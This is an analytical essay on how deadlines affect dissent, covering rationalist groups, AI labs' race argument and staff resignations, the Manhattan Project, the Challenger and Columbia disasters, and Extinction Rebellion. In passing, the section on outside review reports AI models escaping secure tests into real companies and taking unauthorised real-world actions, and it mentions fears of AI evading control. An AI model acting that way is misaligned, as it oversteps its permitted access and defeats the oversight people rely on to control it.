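Brennan blames isolation, long conversations about the group's own psychology, and the lack of any outside measure of success. One interviewee judged whether a project was a cult by whether its members regularly left the house, and the office too if there was one. Someone who meets four believers and no critics can easily conclude that everybody agrees.

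Brennan describes a leader who arranged this on purpose at Black Lotus, a camp he ran at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. When a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others to discuss it with him. Even if three of them thought he was wrong, he could send the fourth to speak to the objector, who never learned that she had three allies. In the torture experiment, students gave way much less when they had even one mild ally, so hiding three could be very effective.

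Black Lotus also counts against the idea that practical work protects people. Its members built things in the desert, and one of them, after years stuck in a dead-end job, successfully ran a team of a dozen. Brennan's interviewees from the group still reported serious abuse. They thought the camp would have been fine without its leader, whereas the interviewees from Leverage didn't blame any one person.

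Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows people from many such groups, gave Brennan another explanation. She said that members of the same organisation can have very different experiences depending on whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Tee Barnett, who had co-founded a charity before joining Leverage, seems to have felt secure enough. When members of his team told him to stay away from a good friend because, they said, he was carrying harmful mental objects between them, he refused and left the team.

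Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs had mattered more than isolation or manipulation. At Leverage, however, the beliefs that did the most obvious damage were about psychology and demons. Benton House shared Leverage's mission but not those beliefs. The mission may still have made them more dangerous, because people who think they are saving the world have a reason to put up with practices they would otherwise stop.

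Brennan interviewed only ten people who had been associated with the groups, plus some who knew the community's early history. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and former clients, and this closeness helped Brennan get honest answers. Most of the groups had already become notorious, and nobody has counted the isolated, inward-looking groups that came to no harm. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups go wrong no more often than other groups, but do so in more interesting ways.

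### The careful company's argument

Unlike a group house, the companies trying to build AGI have customers and large payrolls, and their researchers can easily find other work. But many of their staff also believe that humanity's survival is at stake. They justify building the technology they fear by arguing that somebody will build AGI soon, that a careless company would probably build it badly, and that a careful company should therefore get there first.

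Suppose a careless company that built AGI would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time, and a careful one 20% of the time. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30% to 25%. But if its arrival makes both companies hurry, and hurrying adds more than five percentage points to the risk from each, it should have stayed out. Nobody knows how to measure how much hurrying adds to the risk. Any company can also decide that it is the careful one, which is part of what worried Wei Dai about heroic responsibility.

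This argument makes a delay look even worse than it did to MIRI's researchers, for whom a lost week meant being slightly less prepared. When a company is in a race, a lost week also helps a rival that its staff consider more dangerous. An employee who wants to slow down has to show that the extra care matters more than the lead.

However, the argument depends on a dissatisfied employee having other companies to go to. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Complaints carry more weight when the organisation fears losing the people who make them.

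### Exit and voice at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 after disagreements about the company's direction, and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues the following year. People at Leverage who accepted the rarity narrative thought there was no hope of saving the world anywhere else, whereas Amodei's group left OpenAI to pursue the same mission elsewhere. But their departure deprived OpenAI of some of its strongest internal critics and added another competitor to the race.

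In November 2023 the staff who remained at OpenAI threatened to leave. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was reinstated in less than a week.

Those employees plainly weren't afraid to defy the people legally in charge. But they were defending their chief executive, so we don't know from the letter whether they could have opposed him. Many of them also stood to lose a lot of money. Investors had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed with the company. Colleagues could see who had signed, and it must have been awkward to be one of the last few dozen who hadn't. We therefore can't tell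 from the signatures alone whether people signed out of loyalty, for the money or to conform.

Criticising OpenAI was harder. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened, in its exit papers, to take back equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. The next month thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to take concerns to boards and regulators, and allow open criticism.

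Four of the thirteen still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names. Seven months earlier, hundreds of their colleagues had openly signed a letter supporting Altman. The later letter also had far fewer signatures and didn't respond to a sudden crisis, but the contrast still suggests that staff found it much safer to support the chief executive than to say that the company silenced its critics.

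### Speaking out in 2026

Two years later, many more employees were willing to say that the industry was going too fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that over 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including some senior researchers, backed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Asking for a way to slow everyone down is easier than saying that your own employer should stop, because it doesn't challenge the argument about getting there first.

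Jacob Coxon did challenge it when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't really taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore had no Anthropic shares to protect, although he still had some in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about pressure to do so later and about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He didn't report that anyone had stopped him from objecting.

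Two of his former colleagues who still worked there agreed with much of what he said. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic and led its alignment science. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, added that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were.

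Few companies would tolerate a senior employee saying that their industry might kill everyone. But that danger is part of Anthropic's official reason for existing, so stating it there isn't much of a test of dissent. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan goes further, because it concerns whether the strategy will work. Neither he nor Marks said that Anthropic should leave the race, at least in the statements that Axios and Nolan quote. Coxon did reject the race, but he had resigned.

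Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers played down their fears to the press but expressed them in private. If so, they were censoring their alarm, whereas Taylor suspected the opposite in 2019, when she accused people of having reasons to exaggerate how near AGI was. Axios notes that critics still suspect the companies of frightening people to raise their valuations. A company preparing to sell shares could have both motives, since it wants investors to think its product is powerful but not deadly.

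By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to the Digital Market Reports article *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job gave him a better view than most of how the company handled unwelcome findings, but he had just fallen out with it.

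Nolan reports that, partly in response to the concerns that had led to the July letter, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions in the real world. This is some evidence that employees could influence a decision by speaking up, although the incidents alone might have led to the pauses. The pauses didn't end the race. OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Just over a week after that date, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post saying that racing to build self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

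Staff and leaders may agree about the danger and say so, but keep racing because each company believes that stopping alone would only help the others. When a chief scientist publicly criticises the race his company is in, silence can't be the main reason it continues. Money also makes it harder to stop. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Both companies will have to tell investors about the risks before selling shares, which at least obliges them to explain themselves to outsiders.

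On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many of them did, the companies would lose skilled people and the public would notice. But those who stayed would be the ones with the fewest doubts, so executives would see more agreement around them than before. Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organisation's faults are the first to leave. Staying makes sense for an employee who can change a decision, but one who can only say publicly that the decision is dangerous could do that just as well from outside.

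### No time for reviewers

Outsiders can also check a group's work by reading and criticising its research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that short timelines have made some AI safety researchers less interested in such checks. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

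Researchers can start their next project while they wait for the reviewers, so although three months is an eighth of two years, they mainly lose the time it takes to write the paper. They can also put it online on the first day, as most people in machine learning already do. Being in a hurry is therefore a better reason to publish before the reviews arrive than to avoid reviewers altogether.

Some researchers keep to a small circle for reasons unrelated to a deadline. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." This is close to the isolation that Brennan describes, though these researchers chose it for convenience. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on somebody he already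 knew than to vet a stranger. Such choices save time, but together they fill a field with people who have the same friends.

Traditional peer review isn't a very good check either. Overworked reviewers have handed so many papers to ChatGPT that a leading conference issued a statement condemning the practice. LessWrong often provides faster and more detailed criticism, though mostly from readers who share the community's assumptions. Newcomers are also arriving, and applications to MATS, which trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. But a few donors pay for much of this training, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

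Inside the companies, commercial caution adds to the problem. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large staff of lawyers, policy advisers and communications people reviewed papers before publication and commented mostly on how they would look. He said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review, and that it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides.

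A group of scientists quoted by Transformer feared that insularity had led safety researchers to see too much evidence of AI systems scheming against people. They compared them to researchers fifty years ago who persuaded themselves that apes were learning language. The fear that AI would evade control now looks well founded. As Marks pointed out in September, models from several developers have broken out of secure tests and into real companies without being asked to. Insiders can still recognise a danger early and choose poor remedies for it, and by Marks's account the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Outside criticism would be most useful on these remedies, because an insular group that has overestimated them may not find out until it relies on them.

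## Did deadlines silence doubts at Los Alamos and NASA?

Outsiders know little about how objections fare inside today's AI companies, but far more about how they fared in the wartime atomic bomb project and at NASA, because historians have read the bomb project's secret memos and official investigators questioned NASA engineers after two space shuttles were lost. People in both organisations worked to deadlines, and some had doubts. The records show who set the deadline, whether staff could check it, what happened to the doubters, and whether anyone reconsidered the plan when the reason for it changed.

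### A race against a rival who had dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began because refugee physicists feared that Germany would build one first. Robert Furman, who ran its foreign intelligence, said that the project "was built on fear", according to the Nuclear Museum. General Leslie Groves directed the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed and assembled the bomb.

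The deadline was therefore based on a guess about German progress that was wrong for most of the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans concluded before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. Groves sent a mission to Europe to find out how far they had got, and by November 1944 its head had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

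Many scientists didn't learn this until much later. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German achievements until the last day of the European war. Like Jessica Taylor's colleagues at MIRI, they had to take the deadline largely on trust.

The project's leaders were also thinking about Japan. In May 1943 a high-level committee discussed where to drop the first bomb and favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. One reason was that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would learn less from it than the Germans would. In *"Always" the target?*, Makhijani (1995) calls the discussion a "blue-sky exercise", but he found no sign that anyone planned to use the bomb on Germany. When he told this to Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical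 physicists at Los Alamos, Bethe was amazed, because he had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target.

Germany's defeat removed the scientists' reason for hurrying, but their leaders still had reasons of their own. In March 1945 Groves agreed with a senior War Department official that Germany's defeat would end the race but that the project would still need to go ahead. That same month James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate the project relentlessly if it failed. By then the project had used so much money and scarce material that its leaders needed a result before the war ended.

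### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos from Britain, did reconsider. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Late that year, once he was convinced that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home.

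Rotblat's departure shows how risky it could be to act on a doubt. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that security officers at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could disprove much of it from the dates, and the intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Before he sailed on Christmas Eve, they agreed he would say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

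Rotblat had talked to colleagues about why they stayed, in some cases before the ban and in others long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

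Of Rotblat's groups, only the people who feared for their careers were censoring themselves. The others either had a reason to continue or didn't think the question was theirs to answer. The groups are based on Rotblat's own impressions, and he gives no numbers, but they suggest that many of the people who stayed silent at Los Alamos had no objection to raise.

Security officers had ordered Rotblat to hide his reasons for leaving, which probably made the next doubter's position harder. Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, said decades later that he wished he had walked away when Germany was defeated. He couldn't name anybody who had left or suggested leaving at that time, and said that the idea "simply was not in the air". Rotblat had left for that reason a few months before. Knowing of even one ally might have helped, as in the torture experiment.

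### Too busy to have a doubt

Richard Feynman, then a physicist in his twenties, stayed at Los Alamos to the end. Many years later he told the BBC that he had joined because of the danger from Germany, and that when Germany lost, it never occurred to him to ask whether he should go on. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) summarises his answer by saying that in the race against the clock, Feynman forgot to think about why he had joined.

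In the documentary *Day After Trinity*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Wilson describes working almost every night until he nearly dropped, and says it was very hard to stop and think during the push towards the first test. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist, recalls that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered, because "the machinery had caught us in its trap". The narrator says that Los Alamos sped up and moved to a six-day week soon after American intelligence learned that the German bomb effort had failed.

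Feynman honestly agreed with the project when he joined it, for a reason that later disappeared, and he never checked whether the reason still held. None of the usual explanations for why nobody objects fits his case, because he didn't change his mind to suit the group and had no doubt to hide. An anonymous survey on the day of the surrender, of the kind that would have exposed Thomas Kwa's hidden disagreements at MIRI, would have found none in Feynman's answers, but it might have made him think about whether his reason still held.

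All these men spoke long afterwards, knowing what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It is easier to admit to having been too busy to think than to having badly wanted to see the explosion. Frank Oppenheimer came close to admitting both when he said they were all "anxious to get this thing to go". Long hours and excitement went together at Los Alamos, and nobody can now separate the two from memory.

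### Wilson's meeting

Wilson did raise the question once during the rush, when he put up notices for a meeting about the impact of the "gadget", the scientists' name for the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, he dates the meeting to between January and April 1945 and remembers about twenty people attending; in the film he says between thirty and fifty. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers and suggested he drop it, but Wilson went ahead and invited him.

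Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. The people there asked why they were still building a bomb when the European war was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that the Allies were about to meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If nobody had shown the world the bomb by then, he argued, the army might keep it secret, and the delegates would design the peace without knowing about the worst danger to it. The group found this convincing, and Wilson remembers that they all decided to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could.

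Scientists at Los Alamos could question the strategy, at least at one meeting, and their director answered them with an argument instead of an order. The argument was not a bad one, but it replaced a lapsed deadline with a new one that also lapsed. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, so they wrote it without knowing about the bomb. Wilson doesn't mention a second meeting to discuss the implications.

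The argument also supported only a demonstration. It gave no reason to drop the bomb on a city without warning, and by the summer the government intended to do that.

### Why Chicago objected

The strongest objections came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on the materials for the bomb. Its scientists had largely solved their main problems, and by June 1945 their work had slowed while Los Alamos raced to finish, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Younger physicists had begun holding seminars about what atomic energy would mean after the war. The army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, so they booked a small room with a large anteroom. Two or three could meet officially in the room while the rest held the actual discussion in the anteroom.

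The Franck Report proposed that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. It also argued against hurrying, because an early attack on Japan would start an arms race at once. If a race was coming anyway, the report argued, America should delay its start to build a longer lead. It added that the scientists' compelling reason for working so fast had been fear of Germany.

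A month later the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard had helped to start the project in 1939 by drafting Albert Einstein's warning letter to Roosevelt. He is a good example of the defiant kind of heroic responsibility, because he thought he had to prevent the misuse of work he had begun, and he kept trying new ways to do so when officials blocked him.

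Scientists at the Chicago laboratory had more free time than those at Los Alamos and dissented more openly, which fits the idea that a heavy workload stops people from asking questions. But the two laboratories also differed in other ways, so workload may not explain the difference in dissent.

Secrecy doesn't explain much of the contrast. Both laboratories were under the same army, and the Chicago scientists got round its rules. Wilson, who travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier, also brought news of their discussions back to Los Alamos. He already favoured a demonstration, though he didn't know that Chicago had formally proposed one.

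Leadership explains more. Arthur Compton, who was in charge at Chicago, believed scientists should take part in the decision. His briefing to the staff on 2 June set off the burst of activity that produced the Franck Report, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. At Los Alamos, by contrast, Oppenheimer tried to discourage Wilson's meeting. That summer he persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition, arguing that scientists had no business using political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened.

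But Compton and Oppenheimer largely agreed about the bomb. Both sat on the four-scientist panel that rejected the Franck Report's proposal and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Compton sent the report to Washington with a covering note that Byers thinks he wrote to weaken it. Compton and Oppenheimer differed mainly in how much discussion they encouraged, and that was enough to affect how many of their staff went on record.

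The war with Japan helps explain why most people at both laboratories were willing to carry on. Thousands of soldiers were dying in the Pacific, and a scientist who thought the bomb would end the war sooner had an honest reason to finish it. But the war can't explain why one laboratory objected more than the other, because it was the same for both.

Another difference between the laboratories may matter as much as the workload. The Chicago scientists were asking what the government should do with a bomb that other people were finishing, while the same doubts at Los Alamos would have raised the question of whether to stop work immediately. A slack period therefore gave people time to think and also made their conclusions easier to act on. With only two laboratories and this many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but the Los Alamos scientists' memories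 strongly suggest that the workload played a part.

Speaking up had very little effect. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished writing, the government's advisory committee had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible. Many people at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, were willing to sign Szilard's petition until the military stopped it as a security risk, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Groves held on to the petition until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it, and President Truman never saw it. Groves also looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, and officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", apparently to retaliate against them.

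### The night before Challenger

NASA's shuttle engineers had a more ordinary deadline, a launch schedule their own managers had written. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed the most famous argument about that schedule in its 1986 report on the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. At 8.45 pm Florida time, they joined a conference call with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which oversaw the boosters.

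Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints quickly. The worst leak of hot gas past a ring had happened on the coldest launch so far, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch until the rings were at least that warm.

The managers at Marshall didn't see how Thiokol could blame the cold, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

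Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson went through their case again, and gave up when they saw they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present agreed to launch, and nobody asked the engineers to vote.

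When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but the Marshall managers didn't tell the officials with the final say about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

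Until that last question, the engineers had objected clearly, to the right people, with a specific recommendation. They lost because the managers wanted proof that the launch was dangerous, although contractors usually had to show that it was safe. After that, an engineer who spoke up on the line would have been contradicting his own bosses in front of their biggest customer. Someone who heard only the end of the call would have taken the engineers' silence for agreement.

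The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please NASA, their customer. It also described wider schedule pressure. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990, and had already put off this launch several times. But everyone on the call knew that NASA had set the date, and NASA could have moved it to a warmer day without losing much. That made this deadline easier to check than the threat of a bomb from Hitler.

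With another day, the engineers might also have found the proof they lacked. They had shown the managers mainly the launches on which the rings were damaged. When the commission plotted all the launches, it found damage on all four of the coldest and on only three of about twenty warmer ones. The data already existed at the time of the call, but nobody drew that graph during it.

### The wing nobody photographed

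Seventeen years later NASA lost the shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, again killing a crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

The board devoted a large part of its report to the schedule. NASA had overspent on the International Space Station and was trying to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. It had committed to launching Node 2, the module that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that day. After foam struck another shuttle's booster in October 2002, managers let two more missions fly before the analysis was due. The second was Columbia, which foam also struck. The board found no order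 to put the date first, but it thought the date might have subtly influenced how managers handled both strikes.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times, without success, to get the military to photograph the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who needed the pictures, couldn't find a formal requirement, and dropped the matter. The engineers assessing the damage then learned that they had to show a mandatory need for images, but they couldn't do that without knowing how bad the damage was, which they needed the images to find out. As on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when their managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

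One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later explained that he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads. He clearly censored himself, but he describes a fear of breaking the chain of command, which he would have had without any countdown.

Some managers also believed, without having checked, that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. If they were right, looking for damage would have been a waste of time, just as a strategy review is a waste of time for a group that can't find a better plan. But when NASA studied the question at the board's request, it found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but possible if managers had learned about the damage early enough.

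### Risk that grew by small steps

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules. She writes that she had expected to find, as in the usual account of Challenger, that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage. Engineers studied the ring, decided the margin of safety was still wide, and recommended flying again. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each step looked reasonable and went through the proper reviews. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it would once have regarded as a warning.

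On her account, even the conference call was less unusual than it sounds. Managers at Marshall always questioned contractors harshly, and everyone there expected engineers to support their claims with numbers. Boisjoly's worry was well founded, but the numbers he had to support it were weak. The schedule mattered, but people had long taken it for granted as part of the job, so nobody on the call had to choose between keeping the launch date and protecting the crew.

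If the schedule was to blame, decisions should get worse as a deadline approaches and improve when it is postponed. If Vaughan is right, risks will grow even in years with little schedule pressure, and postponing the deadline won't help much. The O-ring damage supports her explanation, because engineers had accepted it in 1981, when the shuttle flew only twice. So does the foam loss, which began with the first flight. The Columbia board, which Vaughan advised, adopted much of her explanation but also blamed schedule pressure.

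Her account works less well for the people who never came to see the damage as normal. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the joint could fail and kill a crew. He and his colleagues recommended against launching the night before the flight, but the company reversed that recommendation after a half-hour break in which one manager was told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Gradual habit explains why the managers found Boisjoly unconvincing, but not why they couldn't wait another day.

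Something like Vaughan's process happened in the bomb project too. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the project's purpose shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, and thinks the shift was gradual. If he is right, there was no single day when a scientist would obviously have had to decide again whether to take part. Rotblat noticed the shift because he had a clear idea that he was there to prevent Germany from using a bomb.

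### How far this applies to AI researchers

People who expect AGI soon are more like the bomb scientists than the shuttle engineers. NASA's managers could have postponed the launch until a warmer day, but no manager can postpone AGI, because the deadline is an estimate of what others will achieve. An AI company in a race has to guess at its rivals' secret progress, as the Manhattan Project guessed at Germany's. The Manhattan Project did send people to investigate, but their findings did not change its course. A group that wanted to do better could write down in advance which discoveries would remove its reason for hurrying, and who would have to call a meeting if one of them were made.

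The largest difference between Los Alamos and the AI organizations is the state's power over doubters. Groves had security officers, censors and the Espionage Act, and the army could order people not to meet. MIRI's staff kept its secrets because they had agreed to and wanted to keep their jobs. Jacob Coxon could leave Anthropic in September 2026 and publish his reasons the same day, while Rotblat had to invent a story about his wife to explain why he was leaving. But Feynman and Wilson described long hours and an absorbing problem, not fear of the army, and AI researchers also have plenty of both.

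NASA's doubters also had an advantage that AI researchers often lack, because their concern was about hardware that could be tested. Feynman, by then a famous physicist, served on the Rogers Commission. At a public hearing he squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in iced water, and showed that it didn't spring back when he took it out. In a few minutes he demonstrated what Boisjoly had failed to prove on the phone. Researchers can test how capable an AI system is and catch some kinds of misbehaviour, but they can't run a similar test on a plan to control a system that doesn't exist yet. If a director demands proof that such a plan will fail, even a researcher who is right may have none to offer.

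## Do activist and religious movements with deadlines behave the same way?

Among British climate activists, American campaign groups and a small flying-saucer sect, urgency led more visibly to open quarrels, splits and collapse than to conformity. This suggests that urgency alone isn't enough to make people conform. Many movements have nobody with the power that General Groves had to forbid scientists to meet, or that Thiokol's managers had to overrule their engineers, and volunteers can leave whenever they like.

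### How "12 years" became a deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that the world would probably become 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. Headline writers turned the earliest date into a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe, and school strikers and supporters of a Green New Deal repeated it.

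*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a judgment about danger became a deadline. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, first 2°C and then 1.5°C as well. Peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so scientists could convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit without exceeding it. The last step was to work out how many years remained before the world crossed the limit, and some institutes put countdown clocks on their websites.

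Asayama and colleagues feared that a countdown would make politicians judge policies only by whether they met the date, and neglect fairness. Governments might also invoke an emergency to justify authoritarian rule, or try to buy time by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. And if the date passed without a visible disaster, people might stop believing climate scientists. Asayama and colleagues were warning about what could happen, and didn't test whether the deadline silenced anyone inside a campaign.

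In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras called the deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right". The deadline has held up fairly well as a forecast. Average warming exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, although the limit refers to an average over decades. But the climate has no sudden threshold at 1.5°C, and 1.6°C would still be better than 1.7°C. People around MIRI expected no second attempt after somebody built an uncontrollable AI, so their deadline gave them a stronger reason to hurry.

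Campaigners can also replace a deadline that expires. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in the journal *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions didn't start falling by 2020. That deadline passed in June 2020, as Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out. By then many activists had been counting down to 2030 for more than a year.

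### The train at Canning Town

Extinction Rebellion, which launched in Britain in October 2018, demanded that the country cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025. On the morning of 17 October 2019, some of its activists climbed onto trains at three stations in east London. At Canning Town, angry members of the public pulled two of them off the roof.

The activists had announced the tube action two days in advance, and most of the movement was appalled. According to Extinction Rebellion's *Today's tube action* (2019), a team that supports members facing prison passed the objections on to the planners. Some planners withdrew, and the rest went ahead.

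The Independent reported that 72% of more than 3,800 activists in an internal poll had opposed the plan. Left Foot Forward, a political news site, reported that 73% of 3,754 people polled on the messaging app Telegram opposed it in all circumstances. It also reported that an assembly of about 1,500 people in Trafalgar Square had voted against the action the day before. The poll covered only those who chose to answer, but about 2,700 of them opposed the plan, so the planners can't have mistaken silence for agreement.

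They could ignore the vote because Extinction Rebellion let small groups act on their own. An activist told Dazed that members train in non-violence and then form "affinity groups" of 10 to 15 people. A group can do more or less what it likes in the movement's name as long as it keeps to the movement's ten principles. With so many groups free to act alone, one of them was likely to eventually do something that most of the others thought was a mistake, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

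One of the activists defended the action by saying that "there is no option here". An emergency can feel that way to someone who thinks they must answer for the outcome. But the thousands who voted against the action belonged to the same movement and had heard the same warnings, and Extinction Rebellion's London branch called it "Urgent, but a mistake" (Common Dreams, 2019). Urgency didn't make the movement agree, though it may have given a few people a reason to disregard everyone else. The episode fits Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI less well than Wei Dai's complaint that heroic responsibility makes people too defiant.

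Earlier that year, Extinction Rebellion had dropped a planned action at Heathrow airport after its youth wing objected, and apologised for "failing to address adult privilege". Novara Media's *Is Extinction Rebellion's Structure Fit for Purpose?* recounts that a few activists, including the co-founder Roger Hallam, tried it anyway in September under the name Heathrow Pause. After controversial proposals in April and over the summer, the movement began requiring national actions to pass scrutiny by other teams. The new rule didn't cover the Canning Town action, because a small grassroots group had planned it.

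After Canning Town, Extinction Rebellion cancelled a planned shutdown of Gatwick airport and promised to reconsider how it handled feedback. According to Time, donations fell and membership stagnated over the next six months, which forced a rethink. Canning Town may not have been the only cause, because the pandemic made the movement suspend much of its work just after it had announced a new strategy for 2020.

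Members kept questioning the strategy openly. *Extinction Rebellion*, the philosopher Rupert Read's collection of his writings from inside the movement, includes an apology for Canning Town, an internal memo on changing the strategy and a chapter called "2025 No More?"
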